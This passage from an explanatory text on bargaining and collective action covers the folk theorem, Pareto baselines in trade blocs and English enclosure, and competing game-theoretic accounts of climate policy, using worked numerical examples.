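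In the equilibria Fearon analyses, each side is just likely enough to give in to make waiting worthwhile for the other. With the lake's numbers, the towns take an average of ten years to agree if they discount at 10 percent, and twenty years if they discount at 5 percent. On average, neither does better than if it had accepted the worse deal on the first day, because what it loses by waiting cancels out what it gains from the chance of getting the better deal.

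The model has other equilibria in which one side concedes at once, and Fearon does not claim that patient states always reach a stalemate. In his numerical example, the better deal is only 20 percent better than the worse one. With a 10 percent discount rate, the states agree within a year about 63 percent of the time even in the least efficient equilibrium. So a single "cooperate" option does little harm when the possible agreements differ only slightly and having no agreement is much worse. The lake example does not meet these conditions, because agreements A and B differ by 2 tonnes for each town, while the worse one beats having no agreement by only 1 tonne.

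Restricting the states to two deals also matters. Real negotiators can often split the difference, and if they know everything about each other, standard models with many possible offers typically predict immediate agreement. If they are unsure how badly the other side needs a deal, the models make no single prediction, and in some equilibria greater patience still means longer delay. A state can then hold out to show that it does not badly need a deal. In Fearon's version with this kind of uncertainty, the state that loses less from having no agreement holds out longer and gets its preferred deal. He says this supports Krasner's argument about power.

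The historical evidence is mixed. Fearon notes that the last three rounds of world trade talks before he wrote had stalled over who would make concessions, and that a study of the 1978 Bonn economic summit found little sign that fear of broken promises hampered the negotiations. He also warns that such cases may be unrepresentative. Governments that expect cheating have little reason to negotiate seriously, so a researcher who looks only at serious negotiations will see few enforcement problems. By contrast, Drezner (2000) found that enforcement was the main obstacle for economic sanctions that several countries impose together, because private firms evaded the sanctions and governments backed out.

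Fearon's argument also qualifies Oye's advice to consider deadlock first. Two governments that reject every current offer may appear to have no shared interest, even though each is waiting for better terms.

### Why repetition creates many equilibria

When Skyrms turned a repeated prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, he allowed only two rules, always defecting and the trigger rule, so the players had only one way to cooperate. If Bill and Rose keep meeting, they could adopt many other rules.

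Suppose Bill and Rose play the game in the first cap table, and Bill insists on giving in only two rounds out of three, while Rose must give every time. Suppose also that if either departs from this pattern, the other will keep in every later round. Over three rounds, Bill gets 3 in each of the two rounds when both give and 4 in the round when he keeps, an average of 3⅓. Rose gets 3, 3 and 1, an average of 2⅓. She may find the arrangement unfair, but 2⅓ is better than the 2 she would get per round if both kept. If she expects many more rounds and believes that Bill means it, she does best to comply. Bill must also stick to the pattern, because Rose will stop giving if he gives less often.

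Rose could just as well be the one who gives two times in three, or both could give every time, or each could give so rarely that they barely do better than by always keeping. The *folk theorem* is the general result that almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium if the players care enough about later rounds and each gets a higher average payoff than they could guarantee themselves alone. The threat of a breakdown keeps the players to the pattern equally well whether it is fair, unfair or wasteful. The theorem therefore identifies which patterns could last, but not which one the players will settle on.

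### From prisoner's dilemma to a choice of pub

Abram Demski builds on the folk theorem in a LessWrong post, *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*. He claims that most real prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, which makes them resemble stag hunts, as in Skyrms's example. But they have several equilibria on the Pareto frontier, and these favour different players. If each player threatens to defect forever unless the other accepts a particular pattern of play, and the two patterns are incompatible, both end up defecting. Demski concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems.

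He originally said in the title that most stag hunts are "Battle of the Sexes". He changed it after a comment because he agreed that the gender roles were distracting and thought the game was not well known anyway. In his replacement, two friends want to meet but prefer different pubs.

One reader questioned how repetition could turn one game into another, since people can repeat a stag hunt too. Demski answered that "prisoner's dilemma" normally means a game played once, and that the repeated version has its own strategies and equilibria. Another reader pointed out that if the players know which round is the last, they will both defect in it, so they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first round. Since people die, the reader argued, every human game has a last round. A third reader replied that cooperation can still be an equilibrium if nobody knows when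 the game will end, as in Skyrms's example with a 60 percent chance of another round.

A reviewer then tried the argument on five textbook prisoner's dilemmas and judged that the pub game fitted four of them. The reviewer thought it fitted climate negotiations, relationships and the nuclear arms race well, but advertising badly, because rival companies may not discuss their plans. The reviewer counted doping in sport as the fourth success because setting up an anti-doping authority involves negotiation, even though the athlete's own choice still looked like a prisoner's dilemma. This is one person's judgement of five cases, and the reviewer assumed that the parties in each case would all gain from some agreement.

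A negotiator who understands the pub game may sensibly turn down a Pareto improvement, because accepting every improvement lets whoever proposes first choose the agreement. Suppose Lower accepts every offer that beats the status quo. If Upper proposes agreement A first, Lower takes it and moves from 1 tonne to 2. No Pareto improvement can then lead to agreement B, because Upper would lose 2 tonnes by moving to it.

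Demski points to a compromise from another post, in which the parties hold to a standard of fairness without rejecting every unfair offer. Suppose Lower thinks 3 tonnes each is fair and accepts A at random with a probability of 60 percent. By demanding A, Upper expects 2.8 tonnes (60 percent of 4 plus 40 percent of 1), which is less than the 3 it could have by proposing an equal split. Lower expects 1.6 tonnes, which is still better than the 1 tonne it would get by always refusing. However, the towns sometimes end up with no agreement, and they lose more in this way the further apart their ideas of fairness are. The same would hold for AI agents trained on different fairness rules.

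### Even "everyone does the same" needs a definition

The towns might try to avoid the quarrel by agreeing that everyone should do the same. *Three Barriers to Kantian Cooperation under Inequality* (Sloev and Lianos, 2026) examines this idea in a model where a richer and a poorer person can both contribute to a public good. It uses the economist John Roemer's *Kantian equilibrium*, named after Immanuel Kant's principle that you should act only as you could want everyone to act. Before changing your contribution, you ask whether you would want everyone to change theirs in the same proportion.

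If "what you do" means the amount you *give*, each person ends up giving the same share of their income, which Sloev and Lianos describe as equality of sacrifice. If it means the amount you *keep*, one natural result is that each person keeps the same amount, which they describe as equality of outcome.

Suppose the poorer person has 8 coins and the richer has 16. In their model, we can rank the results for each person by multiplying the total contributions by the coins that person keeps. The final columns show these scores.

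| Rule | Poorer gives | Richer gives | Total given | Poorer keeps | Richer keeps | Poorer's score | Richer's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 64 | 64 |
| Same share given | 4 | 8 | 12 | 4 | 8 | 48 | 96 |
| Same amount kept | 2 | 10 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 72 | 72 |

Both versions of "everyone does the same" raise 12 coins for the public good, and both are on the Pareto frontier. The richer person prefers that each give the same share, and the poorer person prefers that each keep the same amount. Giving the same share leaves the poorer person worse off than if each had decided alone. Sloev and Lianos show that in their model this happens whenever the richer person's income is more than 25 percent above the poorer person's. Giving the same share would seem to help both people if we compared it with nobody giving anything.

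Sloev and Lianos assume that both people can bind themselves to whatever they agree, so the disagreement isn't about cheating. In Fearon's terms, the two people have solved the enforcement problem but still have to bargain. A side payment could help. If the richer person first hands over 3 coins and each then gives half of what they have, the scores are 66 and 78, and both do better than by deciding alone. But they would also have to agree on the size of the payment, since any amount between about 2.7 and 5.3 coins would leave both better off than deciding alone. A payment of 4 coins would give them 72 each.

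Defining "the same" by what each person keeps doesn't single out one agreement either. In this example, the Kantian test requires only that the two people keep 12 coins between them. Keeping 6 each passes, but so does the poorer person keeping 4 and the richer 8, which is what happens when each gives the same share. The exact thresholds come from a model with two people and one form of preference. Even so, the example shows that two people can sincerely follow the rule "do what you would want everyone to do" and still disagree about who should pay.

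## Choosing the baseline from which everyone seems to gain

Anyone who says that all parties gain from an agreement is comparing it with some alternative. In the clean-air example, the players, options and payoffs were correct, but the baseline was wrong. The treaty was compared with an outcome in which both states were lax, and that outcome would not have occurred if there had been no treaty.

### A trading bloc and the country outside it

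Suppose a small country trades with two larger neighbours, and each of the three starts with a payoff of 3. Here we can treat the payoffs as amounts. The neighbours then form a bloc whose members favour one another's goods. The small country can stay out and lose customers, or join and accept rules the neighbours wrote.

| | Small country | Each neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| **No bloc** | 3 | 3 |
| **Bloc without the small country** | 1 | 4 |
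| **Bloc with the small country** | 2 | 5 |

Once the bloc exists, joining is a Pareto improvement on staying out, because the small country moves from 1 to 2 and each neighbour from 4 to 5. A modeler who uses this as the baseline will see an agreement that benefits everyone. But compared with having no bloc, the small country has lost 1 and each neighbour has gained 2. Both calculations are right. The gain from joining explains why the small country's government signs, but judging whether the bloc helped the country requires a comparison with having no bloc.

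The choice of baseline matters only when membership is worth more to the small country than exclusion but less than the old status quo, here between 1 and 3. If membership were worth 3.5, the country would gain relative to either baseline, and if it were worth less than 1, the country would stay out.

The neighbours don't have to threaten anyone, because they prefer a bloc without the small country (4) to no bloc (3) and will form one whatever it decides. Its refusal therefore can't stop them. A convincing refusal might stop them if a bloc of two gave each neighbour only 2, because they would then lose by forming it unless the small country gave in.

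A defender of the bloc may reply that nobody owed the small country its old customers. Perhaps it earned its 3 as a middleman, because the neighbours had no direct road between them. If they build a road, the small country loses business, but few people would say they had wronged it. When a robber demands your money or your life, handing over the wallet is better for both of you than the alternative, yet nobody would call the robbery a mutual gain. The neighbours had a right to build their road, but the robber had no right to take away your option of walking home with your wallet. The Pareto test doesn't establish who had such a right, so the modeller needs a separate argument for treating one baseline as the fair one.

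### Gruber's reluctant members

The political scientist Lloyd Gruber built a theory of international institutions on this kind of case in his book *Ruling the World* (2000). He argued that some states have "go-it-alone power", meaning that they can gain by setting up an institution without the others, and that doing so takes away the others' option of keeping the status quo. The others may then join voluntarily while wishing that the institution had never existed. Cafruny (2001), in a review of the book, explains that Gruber was attacking the assumption that cooperation benefits every state that signs up, which neoliberalism and neorealism, the dominant theories in the field, both tend to make.

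One of Gruber's two main cases is the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994. The United States and Canada had made a trade agreement in the late 1980s. Mexico then asked the United States for a similar one, and Canada joined the talks. In *Power Politics and the Free Trade Bandwagon* (1999), Gruber writes that nobody bullied or coerced the Mexican and Canadian governments, yet they entered an arrangement they "genuinely, and intensely, disliked". He argues that they did so to avoid being left behind. On this reading, Mexico was in the small country's position after the first agreement, and Canada was in it once the United States and Mexico looked ready to make a second.

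Gruber's other case is the European Monetary System of 1979, which limited how far its members' exchange rates could move against each other. He argues that France and Germany could go ahead without Italy or Britain, and that this made staying out less attractive than having no system at all.

In *Has Realism Become Cost-Benefit Analysis?*, Rosecrance praises Gruber for new insights into why states join institutions even when balance-of-power thinking suggests they should not. But he disagrees with Gruber about why states have balanced less against each other and why institutions have grown in number and strength.

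Other research suggests that the cases fit the theory unevenly. Cameron, in *North American Free Trade, Public Goods, and Asymmetrical Bargaining*, attributes Canada's reluctance to its politicians' belief that a three-way agreement would bring neither substantial economic benefits nor more political influence. That supports Gruber. But Cameron also says that Mexico sought economic benefits from NAFTA. If its government expected NAFTA to leave Mexico better off than it had been before the first agreement, then Mexico's government was not a reluctant member, and joining was a gain from both baselines. (Whether all Mexicans gained is a further question.)

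The European case has a similar problem. France and Italy joined the exchange-rate arrangement at the start and Britain did not. Aspinwall, another political scientist, argues that neither economic circumstances nor interests can explain the difference. He points to constitutional rules that give some domestic politicians more influence than others, and finds that governments joined where centrists were in power. If exclusion had been very damaging, Britain should have felt pressure to join too. Gruber's defenders could reply that the pressure took time to build, since Britain did join in 1990, though it left two years later.

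A government may sign because it likes the new arrangement or only because it fears being left out, so its signature alone can't settle these disputes. We would need to know whether it would have vetoed the bloc if it could. Records of what ministers said before the bloc was certain to go ahead are better evidence than speeches at the signing ceremony, when every government has reason to sound pleased.

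Members' later behaviour may also help, since reluctant members have more reason to leave. In *Power politics and the institutionalization of international relations* (2005), Gruber asks whether unequal power and the prospect of a change of government have shaped the design of new institutions, including Europe's monetary union. He considers flexibility perhaps the most striking feature of these institutions.

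### The pasture before enclosure

In the bloc example, the modeler chooses between two outcomes that occurred, but a modeler can also use a baseline that never existed. The history of English common land gives a well-known example.

In *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968), the biologist Garrett Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all. Suppose ten herders use it, and an extra cow is worth 10 to its owner but does 15 in damage to the grass, which all ten share equally. A herder who adds a cow gains 10 and loses 1.5 from the damage it does, so each herder is better off adding one, whatever the others do. But if all ten add a cow, each gains 10 and loses 15, ending up 5 worse off. This is a prisoner's dilemma with ten players. The remedy is to limit the herds or divide the pasture into private plots, and either seems to help everyone.

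Many English commons were not open to all, although a modeler who follows the story might treat their enclosure, which replaced shared rights with private ones, as the solution to such a dilemma. In *No Tragedy on the Commons* (1985), the political scientist Susan Cox argued that only certain people had the right to use the commons, and that villages often limited how many animals each could graze. *Governing the Commons* (1990), by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, describes shared pastures, forests and irrigation systems that had lasted for centuries. In the Swiss village of Törbel, for example, nobody could send more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Hardin later said that he should have written about an *unmanaged* commons.

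The invented numbers below show why this matters. Cottagers are villagers who own little or no land and depend on the common for grazing and fuel.

| | Landowners | Cottagers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overgrazed common** | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| **Regulated common** | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| **Enclosed land** | 130 | 15 | 145 |

Enclosure helps both groups compared with an overgrazed common, but compared with a regulated one, the landowners gain and the cottagers lose a quarter of what they had. If the village did regulate its common, a modeler can, without changing any payoffs, turn a distributive conflict into a coordination failure by using the first row as the baseline.

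### What enclosure did to yields and land

A common can be free of overgrazing and still produce less than it might. In *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*, Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) try to measure what enclosure achieved by comparing parishes that enclosed by act of Parliament between 1750 and 1830 with parishes that did not. Their farming data cover about 3,641 parishes, of which 1,163 enclosed in this way.

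Comparing neighbouring parishes is an old method. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2022) began an earlier talk with the example of Arthur Young, an agriculturalist who in 1808 came across two adjoining parishes, Childersley and Hardwicke, whose soil he judged perfectly similar. Wheat yields were 50 percent higher in Childersley, which had enclosed. Such comparisons are difficult because parishes chose whether to apply for enclosure. Those with most to gain were more likely to pay for a petition, while others had already enclosed privately and had little left to gain.

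Heldring and colleagues therefore looked for a cause of enclosure that had nothing to do with a parish's farming. Parliament sent each proposal to a committee, usually made up of local members, which checked it against a long list of rules. They predicted whether a parish would enclose from how often petitions had succeeded in nearby parishes that would have faced a similar committee. The method works only if the committees' strictness had no connection with local harvests except through enclosure. In support, they note that the average member represented 387 parishes and that about 85 percent of elections were uncontested, so one parish could put little pressure on its member.

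By one estimate, enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 percent and inequality in the value of landholdings by 22 points on the Gini scale, which runs from 0 (complete equality) to 100 (complete concentration). The average parish scored 74.

The 45 percent rise in yields applies to parishes where enclosure could depend on the committee, and these probably had more to gain than most. The researchers' estimate of the average effect over all parishes is 75 to 78 percent lower, which would be a rise of about 10 or 11 percent. They think this helps explain why their main result is much larger than those of earlier studies. The economic historian Robert Allen, for example, found that enclosure raised output only slightly and mostly increased inequality.

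A study of plots of land that belonged to charities found that rents rose after enclosure by about 25 percent of the average rent. Higher rent suggests more productive land, but the tenant pays it to the landlord, so a tenant gained only if the extra harvest was worth more than the extra rent.

Heldring and colleagues conclude that the old collective systems did not manage land efficiently, although they note that villagers enforced limits on use through social pressure and the courts of the local manor. According to a Hoover Institution essay based on their work, these rules made it very hard for individuals to try new crops or techniques, though the commons also suffered from the usual problems of relatively open access.

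Much of the gain in wheat probably had little to do with Hardin's problem. Farmers grew wheat in large "open fields", where each already owned scattered strips, rather than on the shared pasture. To plant turnips or introduce a better crop rotation, which restored the soil, a farmer often needed the agreement of neighbours with different interests. Enclosure let each farmer decide alone, and enclosed parishes used both practices more. Their roads also improved, because the acts that divided the land laid out new routes. Heldring and colleagues warn that, because so much changed at once, their results don't isolate the effect of moving from common to private ownership.

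So there was something to gain, but who gained depended on how parishes made the decision. *Enclosure of Rural England Boosted Productivity and Inequality*, a summary of the research by the US National Bureau of Economic Research, explains that enclosure originally required unanimous local agreement. This rule applied the Pareto test, at least to those with a vote, because anyone who expected to lose could refuse. Parliament then let the owners of three quarters of the land, by value, petition for an act over the objections of the rest. If one family owned that much, it could outvote every other landowner in the parish.

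Some people did lose. Heldring and colleagues report that parishes did not compensate every common right, and that some rights were much harder to prove than others. Enclosure was also expensive, so owners who couldn't borrow might have had to sell. In a summary for the Cato Institute, they cite earlier research on Northamptonshire, where the number of small landowners fell by 21 percent in parishes that enclosed and did not change in those that did not. Some owners may have sold willingly at a good price, but the decline is hard to reconcile with the idea that everyone kept their share of a larger harvest.

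Choosing a later date for the comparison changes whose welfare the modeler counts. Defenders of enclosure can point out that many descendants of the cottagers eventually lived better than their ancestors. Heldring and colleagues also find that enclosure raised the share of a parish's workers in manufacturing by about a third. But her great-grandchildren's wages did not compensate a cottager who lost her grazing in 1790. Those who left didn't necessarily find factory work either, since migrants from enclosed parishes were no more likely than other migrants to work in manufacturing.

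### Is the status quo always on the frontier?

In *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argues that changes that harm nobody are never available. He starts from *transaction costs*, the expense and difficulty of making and keeping agreements. He includes ignorance, the difficulty of compensating losers and failure to agree on how to split a gain. The economist Ronald Coase had insisted that these costs are real, and Calabresi infers that they limit what a society can achieve at a given moment.

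If people knew about a change that would help someone and harm nobody, and could make it, nobody would have a reason to object, so they would already have made it. Any change they have not made must therefore either leave someone expecting to lose or require an innovation in technology, knowledge or organization. So society is always on the Pareto frontier or about to reach it. Nobody can criticise the status quo by claiming that a position better for everyone is already available, and economists who recommend a change must say openly whose gains and losses they think matter.

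Calabresi counts every kind of loss, including moral distress, envy and giving up a bargaining chip. If we counted only money, we could find many changes that leave nobody worse off, but we would be deciding that the objectors' other reasons don't matter. A modeler makes the same decision when treating the lake towns' catches as their payoffs.

To see whether the argument proves too much, take Bill and Rose in the first cap table, who get 2 each but would get 3 each from a swap. Suppose each would lose 1.5 by running a penalty for keeping. The enforced swap is then worth only 1.5 each, so they are right to leave things as they are. Calabresi's point holds here, because a modeler who compares 3 with 2 has used an outcome that the players can't reach without losing 1.5 each.

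Suppose instead that having the penalty in place lowers each of their payoffs by 0.5. The swap is now worth 2.5 to each, and both would welcome it. If nobody has set the penalty up yet, Calabresi would say that setting it up moves the frontier outwards, while most economists would say that it moves Bill and Rose to the frontier. The advice is the same either way. Calabresi's argument describes the coordination failure differently, but doesn't make it a conflict of interest.

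The disagreement is about what "available" means. If an outcome is available only when people can reach it with the knowledge and institutions they have today, coordination failures can't last. If it is available whenever they could reach it by building an institution worth its cost, many may last. Calabresi uses the narrower meaning, which makes his thesis very hard to test. When some people know of a better arrangement and the rest have not yet agreed to it, he treats the delay as another transaction cost. No observation could then show that a society was below its frontier, so we learn little about any particular society from the claim that it is on the frontier.

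He makes several concessions that keep the thesis from being absurd. He accepts that forced changes can leave everyone better off in retrospect, and that it may be worth paying someone to persuade people that a change would help them all. In the prisoner's dilemma, he says, the missing organization may either be too expensive or harm somebody else, such as the jailer. So a change that nobody has made may simply be too expensive, even if it would harm no one.

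His argument is most useful for asking anyone who claims that everybody would gain from a change why it hasn't happened already. A parish might have failed to agree unanimously to enclose because some owners expected to lose, because some expected to gain but held out for a larger share, or because it couldn't pay for the surveyors and lawyers. Only the first explanation means that enclosure itself would have harmed someone with a vote. Parliament's three-quarters rule overrode both owners protecting what they had and owners bargaining for more, so we can't tell which kind a parish had from the fact that it enclosed.

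## Treating a divided country as one player: climate policy

People who study international politics often treat a whole country as a single player. This saves a lot of work, but the country's payoff is then a sum of gains and losses that fall on different people. An enclosed parish, for example, could grow more wheat while its cottagers lost their grazing. A modeler who treated the parish as one player would record the extra wheat and miss the conflict within the parish. Political scientists disagree about whether treating countries this way has led their field to misunderstand climate policy.

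### A national gain that one region can veto

Suppose a climate policy would help a country's clean industry and close the mines in its coal regions. Clean industry gains 5 if a neighbouring country adopts the same policy, but only 2 if it doesn't, because the industry then has fewer foreign customers. The coal regions lose 3 either way. We can treat these payoffs as amounts of money.

| | Neighbour adopts | Neighbour does not |
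|---|---|---|
| **Clean industry** | +5 | +2 |
| **Coal regions** | −3 | −3 |
| **"The country"** | +2 | −1 |

If the neighbour is in the same position, and a country that does nothing gets 0, a modeler who uses only the bottom row will draw this table:

| | Neighbour adopts | Neighbour does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Country adopts** | 2, 2 | −1, 0 |
| **Country does not** | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is a stag hunt, in the version where playing safe earns the same whatever the other player does. Each country should adopt the policy if it thinks the other has a more than one in three chance of adopting it. If neither does, the obvious remedy is for each to assure the other that it will, perhaps through a treaty.

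Suppose that no government can pass the policy without the coal regions' votes. These regions lose 3 if it passes and nothing if it fails, whatever the neighbour does, so they vote against it. Assurances from abroad do not change their votes, because doubt about the neighbour was never their reason. An observer who sees only that "the country" refuses to act could easily conclude that it does not trust its neighbour.

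Clean industry could pay the coal regions to accept the policy. If the neighbour also adopts it, clean industry gains 5 and can pay the coal regions 4, which leaves each group 1 better off. If the neighbour doesn't, clean industry gains only 2, which can't cover the coal regions' loss. So in this example, a promise from abroad helps, but only if the country is ready to compensate its losers.

The modeler can also keep the country as one player and use its government's payoffs. If the government counts the coal regions' losses double, the policy is worth 5 − 6 = −1 to it even when the neighbour adopts, so the game is deadlock. With this payoff the modeler correctly predicts that the government will refuse, whereas using the +2 would give the wrong prediction. But the −1 reflects only the government's ranking, so it would be wrong to use it to judge the policy's effect on the population's welfare.

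### Aklin and Mildenberger's challenge

Carbon dioxide warms the whole planet no matter which country emits it, so a country that cuts its emissions pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. This gives it a reason to be a *free rider*, someone who wants a shared good but leaves others to pay for it. Issues in Science and Technology's *Climate Clubs to Overcome Free-Riding* proposes the standard kind of remedy, a club of countries that would press others to take part in climate agreements or face a penalty.

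In *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argue that the evidence for the prisoner's dilemma account of climate policy is weak compared with the account's influence. They think distributive conflict within countries explains climate policy at least as well. Some groups gain from cutting emissions and others lose, and in their view policy depends on which groups have more power.

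If the collective-action account is right, governments would make their climate policies depend on what other countries do, and would do little when no treaty restrains free riders. If distributive conflict drives policy instead, a government would change course when the balance of power at home changes, whether or not other countries act.

Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, high-income countries agreed to limit their emissions to 5 percent below 1990 levels for 2008 to 2012. President George W. Bush abandoned the treaty in 2001, when the United States was the world's largest emitter. Governments that would cut emissions only if others did now had a good reason to stop. But the European Union and Japan ratified the treaty the next year, and the EU opened its carbon market in 2005. Aklin and Mildenberger conclude that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do,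 and with or without a treaty that deals with free-riding.

They also cite surveys that found little enthusiasm for cutting fossil fuel use only if other countries do the same. But people do care what other countries do. Many support economic sanctions against polluters and are willing to shame them publicly, especially when the polluters are breaking a treaty. Bechtel and Scheve found that people are more supportive of a climate agreement when more countries join it and when its members produce more of the world's emissions.

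These results are compatible. If support for a policy rises from 60 to 70 percent when other countries join, their participation matters, but most people were already in favour. A government could then act alone if it needed a simple majority, but not if it needed two thirds.

*Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three later experiments in ten major emitting countries, in which unconditional pledges raised public support. Conditional pledges such as "We will cut if you cut" did not, although one would expect a cautious player in a stag hunt to make them.

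### Byrd-Hagel and Bush's reversal

American politicians have talked as if they feared free riders. In July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd-Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that would bind rich countries without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. One of its two sponsors, Robert Byrd, represented West Virginia, a coal-mining state.

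Aklin and Mildenberger argue that opponents of climate policy used the language of free-riding to strengthen a position they held for domestic reasons. A senator from a coal state has reason to oppose limits on coal whatever China does. But the argument that "other countries will take advantage of us" appeals to many more people than "my state would lose money".

Bush's change of mind is stronger evidence. During his 2000 campaign, he promised to limit carbon dioxide from power plants, but in March 2001 he dropped the promise and rejected Kyoto. He objected that the treaty exempted China and India, but they were already exempt when he made the promise, so their exemption can't explain the change. He also cited domestic concerns: the cost of energy and shortages of electricity in California.

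The Senate vote is harder to explain this way, because ninety-five senators can't all have been protecting coal mines. If Byrd gained allies by talking about free riders, some of those allies presumably cared about free riders, or had voters who did. A politician can persuade people with an insincere argument. The vote therefore fits a story in which the motive came from domestic opponents, but some senators joined them because they or their voters were concerned about other countries.

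Aklin and Mildenberger concede that the two theories often look *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they predict the same behaviour. A government that refuses to cut emissions may be leaving the cost to others, or it may be unable to get the policy past its coal regions. This also limits what Aklin and Mildenberger can claim, because a record that fits both theories doesn't show that distributive conflict is the right one.

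### Ten countries that free ride and still act

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Comment*, object that standard collective-action models make neither of the predictions that Aklin and Mildenberger tested: that governments will match one another's policies, and that they will do nothing without a treaty. If Kennard and Schnakenberg are right, unmatched policies and action without a treaty are not evidence for or against the models.

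A small example shows how this is possible. Ten countries each choose how much effort to put into cutting emissions. Each unit of effort is worth 1 to every country, whichever country makes it. A country's own effort costs it half the square of that effort, so 1 unit costs 0.5, 2 units cost 2 and 10 units cost 50. If a country's effort is *e* and the ten efforts add up to *E*, its payoff is *E* − *e*²/2.

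A country gains 1 from each extra unit of its own effort, and at an effort of *e* the next small increase costs it *e* per unit. It therefore stops at an effort of 1, whatever the other nine do. But each extra unit is worth 10 to all the countries together, so the group does best when each country makes an effort of 10.

| | Each country's effort | Total effort | Each country's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
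| **Nobody acts** | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Each decides alone** | 1 | 10 | 9.5 |
| **All do what is best together** | 10 | 100 | 50 |

In the middle row, every country acts without a treaty and without asking what the others are doing, yet total effort is only a tenth of what would be best for all of them. If one country drops out, the other nine carry on as before. An observer would see much what Aklin and Mildenberger saw after 2001, even though the countries in the example are free-riding on a large scale.

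In other versions, countries do react to one another, but they do more when others do less, which is the opposite of reciprocity. Suppose the value to each country of an extra unit of effort falls as total effort *E* rises, and equals 2 − *E*/10. With the same costs as before, each country again chooses 1. If one drops out, the other nine raise their efforts, but only to about 1.05. A researcher counting climate laws would be very unlikely to notice a 5 percent change.

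Part of the confusion comes from two uses of the word "free-riding". It can mean doing less than would be best for the group because most of the benefit goes to others, or doing less *because others are doing more*. In the first version of the ten-country game, countries free-ride a great deal in the first sense but not at all in the second.

Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) held their position in *Reply*, subtitled "The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics". They expect the theory's defenders to provide the evidence, which is reasonable. The ten-country game shows that the record after Kyoto is compatible with free-riding, but compatibility is a low standard. If countries can be free-riding whether they act or not, and whether they respond to others or ignore them, it is unclear what we would expect to see if they were not free-riding.

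Ten divided countries could produce the same record. Suppose that in each country, green voters want an effort of 3, partly for cleaner local air, and the coal regions want 0. After a long fight, parliament settles on 1. As before, ten countries each make an effort of 1 and ignore the others. But if each government bought out its coal regions, effort would rise to 3, whereas the original game had nobody to buy out. Every country in the original game would welcome a treaty requiring an effort of 10, but in the divided countries the coal regions would oppose it, and even the green voters might think it excessive. To tell the two situations apart, a researcher would need evidence about who opposes what inside each country.

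The collective-action model predicts that a country that captures more of the benefit of its own effort will do more, and researchers can check this without looking inside governments. In the first version of the game, a country that gained 3 from each unit of effort would choose 3. *Explaining National Variation in Climate Change Mitigation*, a working paper, uses a country's size as a measure of how little it has to fear from free riders. It reports that size, combined with a country's own costs and benefits, strongly predicts the difference between its actual emissions and an estimate of what they would otherwise have been. This is a better test than looking for reciprocity, because it checks something the model implies. But large countries also differ from small ones in their industries and politics, and nobody can observe what emissions would otherwise have been.

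### When a policy threatens a group's livelihood

The coal regions' loss of 3 and clean industry's gain of 5 have been fixed so far. Colgan, Green and Hale (2020), in *Asset Revaluation and the Existential Politics of Climate Change*, argue that such numbers change over time and that these changes are central to climate politics. They use "assets" to mean anything that produces income or wealth, including land, machinery and workers' skills. Oil fields and cattle farms are *climate-forcing* assets, because they add to warming. Coastal homes and fisheries are *climate-vulnerable* assets, because warming damages them.

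Climate policy reduces the value of climate-forcing assets, and climate change reduces the value of vulnerable ones. Owners who lose wealth also lose some political power, so each decision affects who will have the power to make the next one. Suppose a small subsidy helps clean industry grow for ten years while the country's mines age. The coal regions might then lose 1 instead of 3 from the policy, and they might no longer have enough voters to block it. A payoff table drawn in the first year would leave out this change, and with it the coal regions' reason for opposing a subsidy that does them little immediate harm.

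Colgan and colleagues use the term "existential politics" for conflicts in which a group could completely lose something of central importance to it. Such losses are hard to compensate. If the coal regions close their mines in return for ten years of payments, they also give up the jobs and votes that made the government offer the payments, and a later government could stop paying. The coal regions may reject an offer of 4 for a loss of 3 because they don't believe they will receive the full 4.

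Buying out the owners of a threatened asset has sometimes worked and sometimes failed. Britain's Parliament compensated slave owners when it abolished slavery, while in the United States, according to Colgan and colleagues, bargaining failures led to a civil war. They present this only as an analogy. The British case also shows that a payment can settle a distributive conflict without being just, because the enslaved people had a far stronger claim to compensation.

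The theory gives a different explanation for some behaviour that looks like free-riding. Saudi Arabia worked to undermine a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science. Saudi Arabia sells oil, so it loses when other countries cut their emissions, and Colgan and colleagues conclude that it was trying to block action by anyone. Behaviour does help to separate the two accounts here, because a free rider would want other countries to cut and would have let the report pass.

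They also note that the five largest private oil companies spend more than $200 million a year on climate-related lobbying. This spending shows that the companies expect policy to affect them, but not how much policy it prevented. The theory also simplifies by sorting people into two groups according to which kind of asset matters most to them, although many investment funds own both kinds, and a single asset, such as an oil rig in the path of hurricanes, can be of both kinds.

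Hale (2018) argues in *Catalytic cooperation* that the main obstacle to climate action is often that governments have no reason to act at all, not that they are waiting for others to pay. Some may gain cleaner air or new industries from cutting emissions, and action can become cheaper as more countries take part. Institutions might therefore do more good by helping willing countries start than by punishing those that hold back.

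### Do governments respond to one another?

There is evidence against Aklin and Mildenberger's claim that governments act regardless of what others do. Much of it comes from the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target and is supposed to strengthen it every five years.

In *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges*, Houser, Larsen and Greenstone (2023) propose a measure called the US Climate Reciprocity Ratio. They calculate how far each country's pledge would reduce its emissions below a "business as usual" projection made at the time, then divide the rest of the world's pledged reductions by those of the United States. If the United States pledged to cut 1 billion tonnes and everyone else pledged 5 billion, the ratio would be 5. A high ratio is evidence against the idea that other countries leave emissions cuts to the United States.

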